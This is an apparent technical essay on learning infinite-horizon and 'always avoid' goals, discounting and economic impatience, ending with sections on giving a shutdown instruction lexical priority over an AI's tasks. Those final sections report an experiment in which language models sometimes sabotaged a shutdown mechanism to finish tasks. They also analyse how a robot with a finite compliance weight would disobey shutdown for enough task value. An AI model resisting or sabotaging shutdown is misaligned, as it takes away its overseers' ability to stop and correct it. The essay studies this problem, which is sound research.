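Suppose the goal is never to enter the bad state. Every policy eventually leaves the starting state, so a policy that succeeds with probability x in one environment succeeds with probability 1 − x in the other. The best policy succeeds with certainty in either, so no policy is within, say, 0.1 of the best in both. If the learner has never seen a transition out of the starting state, its samples look the same in both environments, and in at least one of them it has no more than an even chance of naming a good policy. The chance of seeing no such transition in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The learner's chance of failure is therefore at least half of that in one of the environments, and keeping it down to δ requires

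N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and about 16 million if p is one in ten million. Since p can be as small as we like, no number of samples is enough for every environment. The same argument applies if the goal is to reach the good state eventually or to visit it infinitely often.

To extend the proof to every LTL goal without a fixed horizon, Yang and colleagues find a history at which the utility function jumps. For the lamp keeper, this is the history in which the lamp stays lit. Every such LTL goal has a jump at a history that ends by repeating some finite pattern forever. A finite environment can therefore keep the agent repeating that pattern, with only a rare exit.

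Existing algorithms show the same dependence on p. Yang and colleagues varied p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples an algorithm needed for a 90 per cent chance of success rose steeply as p fell. Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that "always avoid" and "eventually reach" goals have no PAC guarantee.

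### Continuity is sufficient but not necessary

In 2023, Yang and colleagues proved that every continuous utility function is PAC-learnable, whether or not it comes from an LTL formula. If the proof cuts histories off at a horizon H after which the utility can change by at most ε/3, then a policy within ε/3 of the best for the shortened problem is within ε of the best for the original.

The construction treats every string of up to H symbols as a separate state. With ten possible symbols at each step and a horizon of H = 44, there are more than 10⁴⁴ of these states. The theorem guarantees that a finite number of samples is enough, but that number may be far too large to be practical.

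Continuity is not necessary for learnability, since Yang and colleagues give an example of a utility function that is learnable but discontinuous. It penalises only the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer. An agent that controlled the letters would need unlimited memory to produce this sequence on purpose, so the learner can safely choose any policy that looks only at the current state. The discontinuity does not prevent learning because it occurs at a sequence that never settles into a repeating pattern, so no finite environment can keep the agent close to it in the way that the proof for LTL goals requires.

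### One chance in ten million

Suppose an agent must never breach some limit, such as a maximum pressure, and can choose between two actions at every step. One never causes a breach, and the other causes one with probability one in ten million each time. The chance that a million tests of the risky action produce no breach is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 90 per cent, so the tests will usually fail to distinguish the two actions. But if the agent takes the risky action forever, a breach is certain. At one action per second, a million tests take less than 12 days, and the first breach comes after about 116 days on average.

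The probability of never breaching the limit is 1 if the chance of a breach per step is exactly 0, and 0 if that chance is any positive number. An undetectably small error in estimating the chance can therefore switch a policy's value between 1 and 0. But over a thousand steps, the risky action avoids a breach with probability 0.9999, and a small error in the estimate changes that probability only slightly.

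A best policy still exists, which is to take the safe action every time. More generally, "always avoid" has an upper semicontinuous utility function, so by the existence theorem for the waiting problem it has a best policy in every environment. The utility functions for "eventually reach" and "infinitely often" are not upper semicontinuous, but in finite environments every LTL goal has a best policy that needs only finite memory. The difficulty with these goals in finite environments is finding the best policy.

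If an agent acts on reasonable prior beliefs, instead of needing a guarantee for every possible environment, the choice of prior can almost settle whether it considers an action safe forever. An agent that starts with a uniform distribution over the chance of a breach per step gives no weight to a chance of exactly 0, so it remains certain of an eventual breach however many clean trials it sees. Suppose a second agent starts with a probability of one half that the chance is exactly 0, and spreads the other half uniformly. After the same million clean trials, it is 99.9999 per cent sure that the action is safe forever, which is false for the risky action.

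### Assuming a minimum probability

The most common way to restore a guarantee is to assume that every possible transition has a known minimum probability, p_min. The learner can then conclude that a transition is impossible if it hasn't appeared after enough trials. For 99 per cent confidence, this takes about 4,600 trials of an action if p_min is one in a thousand, and about 46 million if it is one in ten million. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses a bound of this kind to work out which transitions exist.

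Checking a policy is no easier than finding one. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether samples can certify that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. Their certificate gives each state a non-negative number, such as the expected number of remaining steps, that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the agent reaches the target. They prove that samples alone can't guarantee a correct certificate, because the only transition to the target may be too rare to appear in them.

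A learner that knows p_min can obtain a certificate, but it may need a very large number of samples. If the shortest route to the target takes at most D steps from any state, Akshay and colleagues' bound on the number of samples is a polynomial in D(2/p_min)ᴰ, among other quantities. For p_min = 0.1, this expression is 24,000 when D is 3 and about 10¹⁴ when D is 10. The bound may be higher than necessary. In all seven of their test environments, a certificate computed from a slightly inaccurate model was correct for the true environment, although their theorem guaranteed this in only four.

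For a permanent prohibition, the main problem with assuming a p_min is that it excludes rare breaches. Suppose the designers of the agent with the pressure limit assume that p_min is one in a million, when the true chance of a breach is one in ten million. They test the risky action about 4.6 million times, which would give 99 per cent confidence if their assumption were true. There is a 63 per cent chance that they see no breach and approve an action that will eventually cause one. The clean record wouldn't reveal their mistake, because they would also expect one from a safe action if their assumption were true.

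Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, avoid having to know p_min by guessing ever smaller values. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that p_min is 2⁻ᵏ and also halves its error tolerances. They prove that, with probability 1, it outputs only optimal policies from some finite stage on. But the learner can't tell when it has reached that stage. In the pressure example, the guess first falls below the true value at stage 24, and nothing in the data distinguishes that stage from stage 10. The guarantee is good for an agent that can keep learning in a simulator, but it can't be used to decide when the agent is ready to leave the simulator.

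Knowing which transitions are possible would be better, even without knowing their probabilities. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents this knowledge as the alternative to a known p_min, and notes that without either, guarantees for unlimited time are impossible in general. If an engineer knows that a valve makes excess pressure physically impossible under one of the actions, the agent can comply forever without sampling. This keeps the prohibition intact, but the knowledge must come from a source other than trial and error.

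### Discounted and average rewards

Another approach is to replace the goal with a similar one that is easier to learn. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a first breach at step k might reduce utility by 0.99ᵏ⁻¹. The utility function is then continuous and PAC-learnable. But taking the risky action forever lowers expected utility by only about 0.00001, although a breach is still certain to happen eventually. A learner that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best may therefore choose to take the risky action forever.

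Discounting can also change which policy is best. Suppose the safe action is available only after a repair that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a breach. Under the original goal, the agent should make the repair, since this gives it a 99 per cent chance of never breaching the limit, against none if it carries on with the risky action. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted loss is 0.01 for the repair and 0.00001 for carrying on, so the agent should carry on. The repair is better only if the discount factor is above about 0.99999. If the risky action caused a breach only once in a billion steps, that threshold would be about 0.9999999. The right discount factor therefore depends on the risky action's chance of causing a breach, which the learner doesn't know. Yang and colleagues make the same point about several published substitutes for LTL goals, which give the right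 policy only at settings that depend on the transition probabilities.

Alur and colleagues prove a more general limitation. If a translation of "always avoid" goals into discounted rewards doesn't use the unknown probabilities, it can't ensure that nearly optimal policies for the rewards are nearly optimal for the original goal. This is true even if the translation may also modify the environment.

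In 2017, Michael Littman and co-authors proposed a version of LTL whose operators expire at random. If "always" has a 1 per cent chance of expiring at each step, a prohibition lasts for 100 steps on average, and breaches after it expires don't count. Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that goals written in this version are PAC-learnable. For this prohibition, the first 459 steps determine the utility to within 0.01, as they do for a discount factor of 0.99. The substitute makes the loss more explicit, since the formula specifies how long the prohibition is likely to last.

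Average rewards can preserve the prohibition exactly. If the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step before the first breach and 0 from then on, its long-run average reward is 1 when it never breaches the limit and 0 when it does. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives a translation of this kind that covers all LTL goals and doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. But the new utility function has the same jump as the old one, so the translation can't provide a PAC guarantee. The learner approaches the best value in the limit, but there is no way to tell how close it is at any given time.

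Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, want an agent to learn in a single run that is never reset. They restrict their method to goals that stay satisfied when any finite stretch is added to the start of a history that satisfies them. "Eventually reach B" and "return to C infinitely often" qualify, but "always avoid A" doesn't, because the added stretch might enter A. The nearest goal that qualifies is F G ¬A, "eventually stop entering A permanently", which allows any finite number of breaches. This goal suits an agent that has to learn from its mistakes, but it can't express a prohibition that a single breach would make pointless, such as one on releasing a pathogen.

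### Shorter horizons

A designer could instead tell the agent to avoid a breach for a fixed number of steps. This goal is PAC-learnable, and the prohibition applies in full until the deadline. Breaches after the deadline don't count, so an agent with any other reason to cause one can wait until then.

Renewing the prohibition every thousand steps removes the deadline, but the risk of violating it accumulates. If the agent has a 99 per cent chance of complying in each thousand-step period, its chance of complying for a thousand periods is about 0.004 per cent. To keep the total risk small, the agent has to tolerate less risk in each new period. For example, if it allows a risk of 0.006/k² in period k, the total stays below 1 per cent forever.

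In the pressure example, an agent with an accurate simulator can achieve this without knowing which action is risky or how likely a breach is. It uses one action until a breach occurs in a simulated test, then switches permanently to the other. Let p be the risky action's chance of a breach per step. The probability that this action passes n tests and then causes a breach in the next thousand steps is at most 1,000p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most 1,000/(2.718n) whatever p is. The agent therefore needs to have completed about 61,000 × k² tests before period k, or about 610 million before the hundredth period.

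This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent never finishes testing. The result also relies on one of the two actions being perfectly safe at every step. In an environment with more states, an agent that avoids a breach in one period may end up in a state where it can't avoid one in the next. To prevent this, the agent would have to look beyond the current period.

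## Caring about the distant future

Jessica Taylor came to doubt the continuity requirement by asking whether there is some time t such that a flourishing civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever. If the utility function is continuous in the product topology, there must be such a t, because histories in which the civilisation dies later and later converge to the one in which it never dies.

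Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.999 and gets the same reward at every step for which the civilisation flourishes. Everything after step 10,000 then accounts for 0.999^10,000 of the total value, or about 0.0045 per cent. The agent must choose between two plans. One guarantees 10,000 good steps followed by extinction. The other has a 1-in-10,000 risk of immediate extinction, and otherwise flourishing continues forever. If an endless good future is worth 1, the guarantee is worth 0.99995 and the gamble 0.9999, so the agent chooses the plan that ends in certain extinction. With a discount factor of 0.9999 it would take the gamble, but not if the guarantee ran to 100,000 steps.

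### Impatience from simple postulates

Economists met the same issue when they tried to rank infinite streams of consumption or well-being, with one number for each generation. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few postulates that don't mention impatience nevertheless imply it for broad classes of streams. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out a version that Koopmans published in 1972. It has five postulates for a complete and transitive ranking:

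- Continuity: the ranking is continuous in the sup norm, which makes the distance between two streams the largest gap between them in any one period.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone sometimes matters.
- Independence: what two streams have in common doesn't affect their ranking.
- Stationarity: delaying two streams by one period, and giving both the same first entry, doesn't change their ranking.
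- Monotonicity: a stream that is at least as good for every generation is at least as good overall.

If a ranking satisfies all five conditions, it orders streams by a discounted sum, u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …, with α strictly between 0 and 1.

An example shows why α can't be 1. In one stream, every generation has 10 units. In a second, the first generation has 1 unit and every later generation has 10 + ε. If all generations counted equally, the later gains would add up to more than the first generation's loss for any ε above 0, so the second stream would be better. But as ε shrinks to 0, the second stream approaches one in which the first generation has 1 unit and every later generation has 10. By continuity, that stream would have to be at least as good as the original, although it is worse for one generation and better for none. With α below 1, the weighted gains add up to a finite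 total that shrinks to 0 along with ε, so they can't make up for the loss when ε is small enough.

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* presents sensitivity as partly an ethical condition, because it stops a planner from ignoring one generation's loss even if starving that generation would permanently improve life for all the others. It also calls stationarity the most debatable postulate.

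Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, dropped most of this structure and still found a conflict. No complete and transitive ranking of streams with entries between 0 and 1 can simultaneously be continuous in the sup norm, rank two streams equally if they differ only by a swap of two generations' levels, and rank a stream higher whenever one generation is better off and none is worse off.

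A short proof uses ladders of numbers, where ladder n is 0, 1/n, 2/n, and so on up to 1. Let stream y be 0 followed by ladder 1, ladder 2, ladder 3, and so on, and let stream x be the same except that it begins with 1. Then x is better than y, because the first generation gains and nobody loses. For any n, we can rearrange y by moving the 1 at the top of ladder n to the first generation, moving each remaining entry of that ladder up one place, and putting the first generation's 0 at the bottom. This rearranges the levels of only finitely many generations, so the result is exactly as good as y. It also differs from x by at most 1/n for any generation. As n grows, these rearranged streams converge to x, so continuity makes x exactly as good as y, which contradicts x being better.

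Lauwers proved in 2010 that the trouble remains without any continuity assumption, even for streams of 0s and 1s. The axiom of choice implies that some complete ranking treats generations equally, never counts an improvement as a loss, and counts an improvement for infinitely many generations as a gain. But no such ranking has an explicit description. An agent that wants to treat all times alike, using a ranking that can be described explicitly, would have to leave some pairs of streams unranked or ignore some improvements.

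### Myopia and future-blindness

In *Myopic Economic Agents*, Brown and Lewis asked which topologies force every continuous preference to be impatient. Their streams are arbitrary bounded sequences of real numbers. They call an agent myopic if, whenever it prefers x to y, it also prefers x to y plus any bounded improvement that starts late enough. Suppose x gives 3 units per period and y gives 2, and the agent values units linearly with a discount factor of 0.999. Adding 10 units per period to y makes it better than x if the extra units start soon, but not if they start after period 2,302.

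A finer topology makes more preferences continuous, so the topology of interest is the finest one in which every continuous preference is still myopic. Brown and Lewis proved that this is the Mackey topology. *Myopic Topologies on General Commodity Spaces* (Raut, 1986) specifies that the comparison covers only locally convex topologies in which distinct streams can be separated. A locally convex topology comes from a family of seminorms, each of which measures the size of a stream. Doubling a stream doubles its size, and the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, but streams other than zero can have size 0. Each seminorm for the Mackey topology multiplies the entries of a stream by weights that tend to 0 and takes the largest absolute value.

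Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, answer the corresponding question for the product topology. They define a stronger kind of impatience, eventual blindness, in which the improvement may grow as it is delayed. A preference is eventually blind if, for any x preferred to y and any sequence of bounded streams z₁, z₂, …, there is a period N such that for every n ≥ N the agent still prefers x to y even when zₙ is added to y after period n. The myopic agent above is not eventually blind. An extra 2ⁿ units in every period after n has a discounted value of 1.998ⁿ, which grows with the delay.

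They prove that the product topology is the finest locally convex topology in which every continuous preference is eventually blind. They first show that a topology has this property if and only if late additions always converge to zero, whatever their size. For one direction, suppose late additions converge to zero and x is strictly better than y, but y with the late additions is at least as good as x for infinitely many n. These streams converge to y, so by continuity y is at least as good as x, which is a contradiction. For the other direction, each seminorm defines a continuous preference for streams with a larger seminorm. If that preference is eventually blind, any stream with a positive seminorm must beat all sufficiently late additions, so the seminorms of those additions must tend to 0.

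The next step is a rescaling. Suppose some seminorm gave a positive size to additions that start arbitrarily late. We could multiply each of these additions by a constant so that its size was exactly 1, and they would then not converge to zero. So every permitted seminorm must ignore everything after some period N, where N depends on the seminorm. Such a seminorm is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the first entries, up to period N. Closeness in each period separately is therefore enough for closeness in every permitted seminorm, and this is the product topology. (Andrade and colleagues finish the proof by a different route, through the linear functions that are continuous in each topology.)

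| Behaviour | Late improvements that the agent ignores | Finest topology that forces it |
|---|---|---|
| N-blindness | all those after a fixed period N | closeness up to period N only |
| Eventual blindness | those that start late enough, even if they grow with the delay | product topology |
| Myopia | any fixed one that starts late enough | Mackey topology |

Even an ordinary discounted sum of consumption isn't continuous in the product topology. Andrade and colleagues weight successive periods by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and consider streams with k + 1 zeros followed by 2^(k+1) forever. Every such stream has utility 1, but as k grows, the streams converge to the all-zero stream, which has utility 0. Discounted reward was continuous in the earlier examples because no reward could exceed 1. Andrade and colleagues make the sum continuous in the same way, by replacing consumption x with x/(1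 + |x|), which is always less than 1.

For streams whose entries all lie between 0 and 1, myopia and eventual blindness are equivalent. The weights in the Mackey seminorms tend to 0, so bounded entries in late periods contribute almost nothing, and the Mackey and product topologies agree on these streams. So for the agents in most learning models, continuity in the product topology is no stronger than ordinary myopia.

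"Blindness" is also a slightly harsh word, because a discounting agent does care about step 1,000,000 when two plans are otherwise equal. But changes that come late enough can't reverse a strict preference. Eventually blind agents can also have discontinuous preferences. For example, an agent that ranks streams by the first period in which they differ ignores all later periods, but its preferences are discontinuous even in the sup norm.

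### Patience without compactness

The sup norm permits more patience. A stream with a single unit in period n and zeros elsewhere is at distance 1 from the stream of zeros, however large n is, so continuity doesn't require the unit's value to shrink as n grows. An agent that cares only about the long-run level of a stream (its limit inferior, which is the limit if the stream converges) has a continuous utility function. But the single-unit streams are also at distance 1 from each other, so no subsequence of them converges. The space of streams with entries between 0 and 1 is therefore no longer compact, so the proof that a best policy exists fails.

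This failure can occur. Suppose an agent gets 0.5 per step and can at any time begin a project that gives it nothing for 100 steps and then 1 per step forever. Half of its utility is a discounted average with a factor of 0.99, and the other half is the long-run level. This utility is continuous in the sup norm, since switching from one stream to another changes each half by at most the largest gap between the two streams at any step.

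If the agent begins at once, its utility is about 0.683. If it waits 500 steps first, its utility is about 0.7496, because the delay makes the hardship count for very little in the discounted half and leaves the long-run half unchanged. Utility keeps rising towards 0.75 as the agent waits longer, but falls to 0.5 if it never begins. Because the agent cares about the distant future, it has no best plan. Koopmans described a similar case in the theory of economic growth, in his paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, where further delaying the time at which an initial sacrifice pays off always increases utility.

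Trade between agents raises the same difficulty. An allocation is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Araujo (1985), in *Lack of Pareto Optimal Allocations in Economies with Infinitely Many Commodities*, proved that for any topology stronger than the Mackey topology, there is an otherwise well-behaved economy, with preferences continuous in that topology, that has no efficient allocation everyone likes at least as much as what they started with. Araujo also proved a converse, that continuity guarantees such allocations when it implies impatience.

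*Beyond the Horizon* (Eveson and Thijssen, 2013) goes through Araujo's example. Two people each own one unit of a good in every period. Ann discounts the future by a half per period, and Ben cares only about the long-run level of his consumption. If Ann takes everything up to period n and Ben takes everything afterwards, Ben is as well off as he can be. Delaying the handover by one period makes Ann better off without making Ben worse off. But if the handover never comes, Ben gets nothing, which is worse for him than keeping his own goods. Any arrangement that Ben would accept leaves him some consumption in some period. Giving that period's consumption to Ann would make her better off and Ben no worse off, so no such arrangement is efficient.

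Eveson and Thijssen find it paradoxical that a model in which the long run matters seems to need agents who don't care about it. They try to resolve this by allowing only consumption streams that converge, and by giving each agent a discounted utility plus some weight on consumption "at infinity", the level to which the stream converges. In their model, every combination of utilities that the agents can approach arbitrarily closely is attainable if and only if, for every pair of agents, the ratio of their weights on period t tends to the ratio of their weights on infinity. Otherwise the best division for late periods doesn't approach the best division at infinity, and it is better to delay the change from one to the other.

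Efficiency therefore requires agents to agree about time, but they can agree without being impatient. This weakens Araujo's theorem as an argument for impatience, especially for a lone agent, who has nobody to trade with. But a single agent can have the same conflict if it combines Ann's concerns with Ben's, as the agent with the project does.

A suitable topology can even impose the opposite bias. *Hyperopic topologies on l∞* constructs the largest locally convex topology in which every agent with continuous preferences values only the long run. Lauwers regards continuity axioms for infinite streams as controversial because what they exclude depends on the choice of topology. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson wrote in 1980 that such an assumption "also reflects a value judgement", and these results support his claim.

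### A bonus for lasting forever

Conditions other than continuity in the product topology can also guarantee a best policy. A comment on *Anatomy of multiversal utility functions* suggests a utility of 1 − exp(−T/τ) for a life of T years and 2 for an endless life, where τ is a fixed number of years. If τ is 100, a life of 100 years is worth 0.632 and a life of 1,000 years is worth 0.99995. Every finite life is worth less than half as much as an endless one, so an agent with this utility function answers no to Taylor's question.

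As T grows, the utilities approach 1, and at the limit they jump to 2. The function is therefore upper semicontinuous, so a best policy exists in every environment of the kind described earlier. The agent also doesn't give permanence lexical priority. It prefers a certain 100 years of life to a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of endless life and a 70 per cent chance of immediate death, because the gamble's expected utility is only 0.6. If the chance of endless life is above one half, the agent prefers the gamble to any finite life.

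The agent with the project also gets a bonus for a permanent outcome, but its utility jumps down in the limit. This is because the project leads to a state the agent can enter at any time, whereas life is something an agent already has and can lose only once. Upper semicontinuity permits a bonus for never losing something but excludes many bonuses for eventually attaining something. Since extinction is irreversible, upper semicontinuity permits a concern to avoid it forever.

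The endless-life utility is the sum of a continuous function and the lamp keeper's utility, and it has the same other difficulties as the keeper's, in that no program can evaluate it and learning from samples can't guarantee a nearly optimal policy. As with the pressure limit, a constant risk makes eventual failure certain, so the bonus adds nothing to the expected utility of an agent that faces one. But if the chance of death is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the agent survives forever with probability one half, and the bonus adds 0.5. The bonus gives the agent a reason to reduce risk towards zero fast enough to have a chance of surviving forever, but no reason to reduce a constant risk to a lower constant level. If no available plan makes endless life possible, the agent behaves as if its utility function had only the continuous part.

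### A forest that dies later

Lauwers gives an example in which discounting leads to extinction even though a sustainable plan is available. Generations can cut a forest at a rate that lets it survive, which gives each of them a utility of 0.25 forever. Or n generations can hold back and get 0.1 each, after which the next n get 1 each and exhaust the forest, leaving 0 for everyone after that. With a discount factor β, scaled so that a constant stream keeps its own value, the second plan is worth

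0.1(1 − βⁿ) + βⁿ − β²ⁿ.

This reaches its maximum of 0.3025 when βⁿ is 0.45. For a discount factor of 0.999, the best n is about 798, and the forest dies after about 1,600 generations. For a factor of 0.9999, it dies after about 16,000. However close the factor is to 1, some plan that destroys the forest beats the sustainable one.

This is a serious problem for the reply that continuity is harmless because the horizon can be as long as we like. Making the agent more patient doesn't lead it to save the forest, but giving it a bonus of 0.06 for a forest that never dies does, because the bonus raises the value of the sustainable plan to 0.31. Such a bonus is upper semicontinuous.

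Defenders of discounting also have an ethical argument. Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment by the first generation that yields a benefit forever. Without discounting, the total benefit is infinite and the cost finite, so the best plan would almost sacrifice the first generation. Arrow thought it wrong to demand so much of anyone. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) contrast what they see as Arrow's perhaps reluctant acceptance of Koopmans's reasoning with Frank Ramsey's view that discounting future enjoyments is ethically indefensible. Koopmans preferred neutrality between generations on ethical grounds, but he considered it "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" to deny distant generations permanently higher consumption in order to avoid a large sacrifice now.

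Lauwers replies that Arrow's argument assumes that well-being never declines. If growth is followed by decline, the later generations that discounting neglects are also worse off. The discount rate matters too, and Koopmans's postulates don't determine it. At 1.4 per cent a year, a dollar invested now must return about $16 in 200 years to be worthwhile, and at 2.7 per cent it must return about $206.

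Arrow's argument works against unlimited concern for the future, but a bounded bonus for permanence doesn't have the same consequence. In the forest example, a bonus of 0.06 would never justify a sacrifice worth more than 0.06 in discounted utility. (Patience may have another cost in artificial agents, since the philosopher Elliott Thornley has a theorem that links it to resisting shutdown.)

The practical argument for continuity is that agents are finite. Andrade and colleagues suggest that people may rationally ignore distant dates because considering them all takes too much effort, and a continuous utility function lets a planner stop at a finite horizon with a known error. But a planner that cares whether the forest survives forever can also stop at step 1,000. It can give a higher value to plans that leave the forest standing at that step, based on its estimate of the chance that the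 forest will then survive forever. As with permanent prohibitions, the planner can't get that estimate from samples alone, so it also needs some prior knowledge of how forests die.

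## A shutdown instruction that outranks every other goal

Enough of some other good can outweigh a bonus for lasting forever. An instruction to shut down seems to need stronger priority, because an agent that ignores it whenever the task is valuable enough isn't under reliable control. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that the instruction must have lexical priority over everything else the agent is asked to do. Such an agent's preferences are "non-Archimedean", meaning that they violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom. They cite a 2025 experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

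### Obeying in both directions

In their model, a robot chooses a pair (a, x). The first entry is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it stays on, and x is what it does about its task. The human has either asked for a shutdown or not. Benavoli and colleagues want the robot's preferences to satisfy three desiderata:

- D1: If the human asks for a shutdown, the robot never prefers to block it.
- D2: If the human doesn't ask for a shutdown, the robot never prefers to cause one.
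- D3: The robot's preferences about the task don't depend on whether it shuts down, and its preferences about shutting down don't depend on the task.

With finitely many acts and orderly preferences, D3 implies that utility is a sum, s(a) + v(x), where s is the value of shutting down or staying on and v is the value of the task. Suppose s does not depend on what the human asked for. D1 must hold for every pair of task acts, including two identical ones, so s(1) must be greater than s(0). By the same argument, D2 requires s(0) to be greater than s(1), which is a contradiction.

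The continuity axiom plays no part in this. The contradiction arises because a fixed preference for being on or off can't suit two opposite instructions. (Thornley's theorems about shutdown, which Benavoli and colleagues set out to re-prove in their own framework, describe a similar dilemma.)

They repair this by letting s depend on the instruction. The robot gets a bonus γ for following the human's instruction, whichever one it was, so its utility is v(x) + γ if it complies and v(x) if it doesn't. All three desiderata hold if γ is larger than the largest possible difference in task value. If task values run from 0 to 10, a bonus of 11 is enough, since complying is then worth at least 11 and disobeying at most 10.

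A robot may fail to learn this utility function from examples of human preferences. If the examples leave out what the human had asked for, the robot learns whichever of "on" and "off" people preferred more often, and violates D1 or D2. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the bonus and learning only the task values.

But a bonus of 11 is no longer enough if disobeying lets the robot complete two tasks worth 10 each. For k such tasks the bonus has to exceed 10k, so no finite bonus is enough if k can be arbitrarily large. An infinite bonus would cover every k, but ∞ + 3 and ∞ + 8 are both ∞, so a robot that complied would be indifferent to how well it did its task. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a pair (c, v), where c is 1 if the robot complies and 0 if it doesn't, and v is the value of what it achieves on its task. The robot compares the first entries and looks at the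 second only if the first are equal. It therefore prefers (1, 3) to (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 8) to (1, 3).

### Utilities with more than one entry

This robot violates the continuity axiom because no gain in task value makes up for any chance of disobedience. Continuity requires that some gamble between (1, 10) and (0, 10) be exactly as good to the robot as complying and doing the task badly, (1, 0). But the robot prefers (1, 0) if the gamble has any chance of giving (0, 10), and prefers the gamble if it is certain to give (1, 10), so no probability makes it indifferent.

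In 1954 Melvin Hausner published a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without the continuity axiom. The agent still maximises expected utility, but each outcome's utility is a list of numbers. The agent averages each entry separately and compares the averages in order, starting with the first.

Lists of utilities handle risk better than infinite utilities. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor choosing between three medications that would all cure a fatal disease. The probability of a fatal reaction is 0.2 for the first, 0.01 for the second and one in a hundred million for the third. If a death has a utility of minus infinity, each medication has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. If deaths instead have their own entry in a list, the expected values of that entry are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001,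 and the third medication is best.

A single real number can't replace a list of two real numbers if each entry can take any real value. Suppose some real-valued function u represented the lexical order on such pairs. For each c, u(c, 0) is less than u(c, 1), so there is a rational number between them. If c is less than c′, then u(c, 1) is less than u(c′, 0), so the rational numbers for c and c′ are different. Each real number would then be matched with a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than rational ones.

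The lexical order is complete and transitive, so by a theorem of Gérard Debreu it must lack topological continuity. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, studies the family of all utility functions that respect a given ranking, and finds that for lexical preferences continuity reduces this family to a single function, up to scale. That function ignores the second entry. A continuous function that respects the ranking can't put (c, 1) above (c, 0), because (c, 1) ranks below (c + ε, 0) for every ε above 0.

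### When a large weight is enough

The robot's first entry has only two possible values, so the argument about rational numbers doesn't apply to it. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the utility function with a large enough finite bonus ranks all acts the same way as the lexical pair. So on a finite set of acts, their desiderata don't require the robot to violate the continuity axiom. A real-valued function can represent the ranking even when task values have no upper limit. One example is 2c + v/(1 + |v|), in which the second term always lies between −1 and 1, so it can never make up for a difference in c.

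The drawback of this function is that each further task adds less than the one before. If every task has a v of 1, the first adds 0.5 and the tenth adds about 0.009. Martin Smith objects to a similar way of ranking one death above any number of headaches because it values some people's well-being less than others'. That objection is weak when applied to a robot's errands. But the robot would also prefer completing one task for certain to an even chance of completing a hundred, which few employers would want. If task values must simply be added together, and nobody knows a limit on their total, no finite bonus is sure to be large enough.

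A more basic problem arises when the robot chooses between lotteries, because the first entry is then its chance of complying, which can be any number from 0 to 1. By the argument about rational numbers, no real-valued function gives the lexical ranking of all lotteries. A large weight still works for a finite list of lotteries. Any weight above d/δ is enough, where d is the largest difference in expected task value and δ is the smallest nonzero difference in the chance of complying. With d = 10 and δ = one in a million, this threshold is ten million, and it grows without limit as δ shrinks towards 0.

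"Requires" is therefore too strong for the shutdown problem as D1 to D3 state it, and is correct only if the instruction must take priority over any number of tasks, or at any odds. Other designs also keep ordinary utility maximisation. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent and proves that, in a large class of non-hostile environments, the agent doesn't resist changes to its goals.

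### One chance in a trillion

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) and *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) raise a serious objection to priority at any odds. An absolute rule tells us what to do when we know that an act would break it, but most acts only have some chance of breaking it. If the rule forbids any such chance, it forbids almost everything. Huemer's example is Elizabeth Anscombe's view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. A court that accepted no risk of punishing an innocent person could never convict anyone.

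Suppose fetching coffee from a kitchen with thick walls would raise the robot's chance of missing a shutdown instruction by one in a trillion. A lexical robot stays where it is, however much the human wants coffee. Almost anything the robot does will slightly affect its reception, battery or wiring, so exact ties on the first criterion are rare. Its preferences about its tasks, which were supposed to make it useful, therefore almost never affect what it does.

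A robot that gives compliance a weight of one million trades it off against task value instead. The table shows how much task value each robot would give up to avoid an increase in the chance of disobeying.

| Increase in the chance of disobeying | Lexical robot | Robot with a weight of one million |
|---|---|---|
| certain disobedience instead of none | any amount | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | any amount | 1,000 |
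| 1 in 1 million | any amount | 1 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | any amount | 0.000001 |

If coffee is worth 10, the second robot fetches it unless doing so raises the chance of missing a shutdown instruction by more than one in 100,000. That may be too much risk. If the robot ran a million errands at exactly this level, and each had an instruction to miss, it would miss about ten. It would also disobey an instruction it had received if that let it complete a task it valued at two million. The designer can choose a larger weight, but has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how valuable a task can be.

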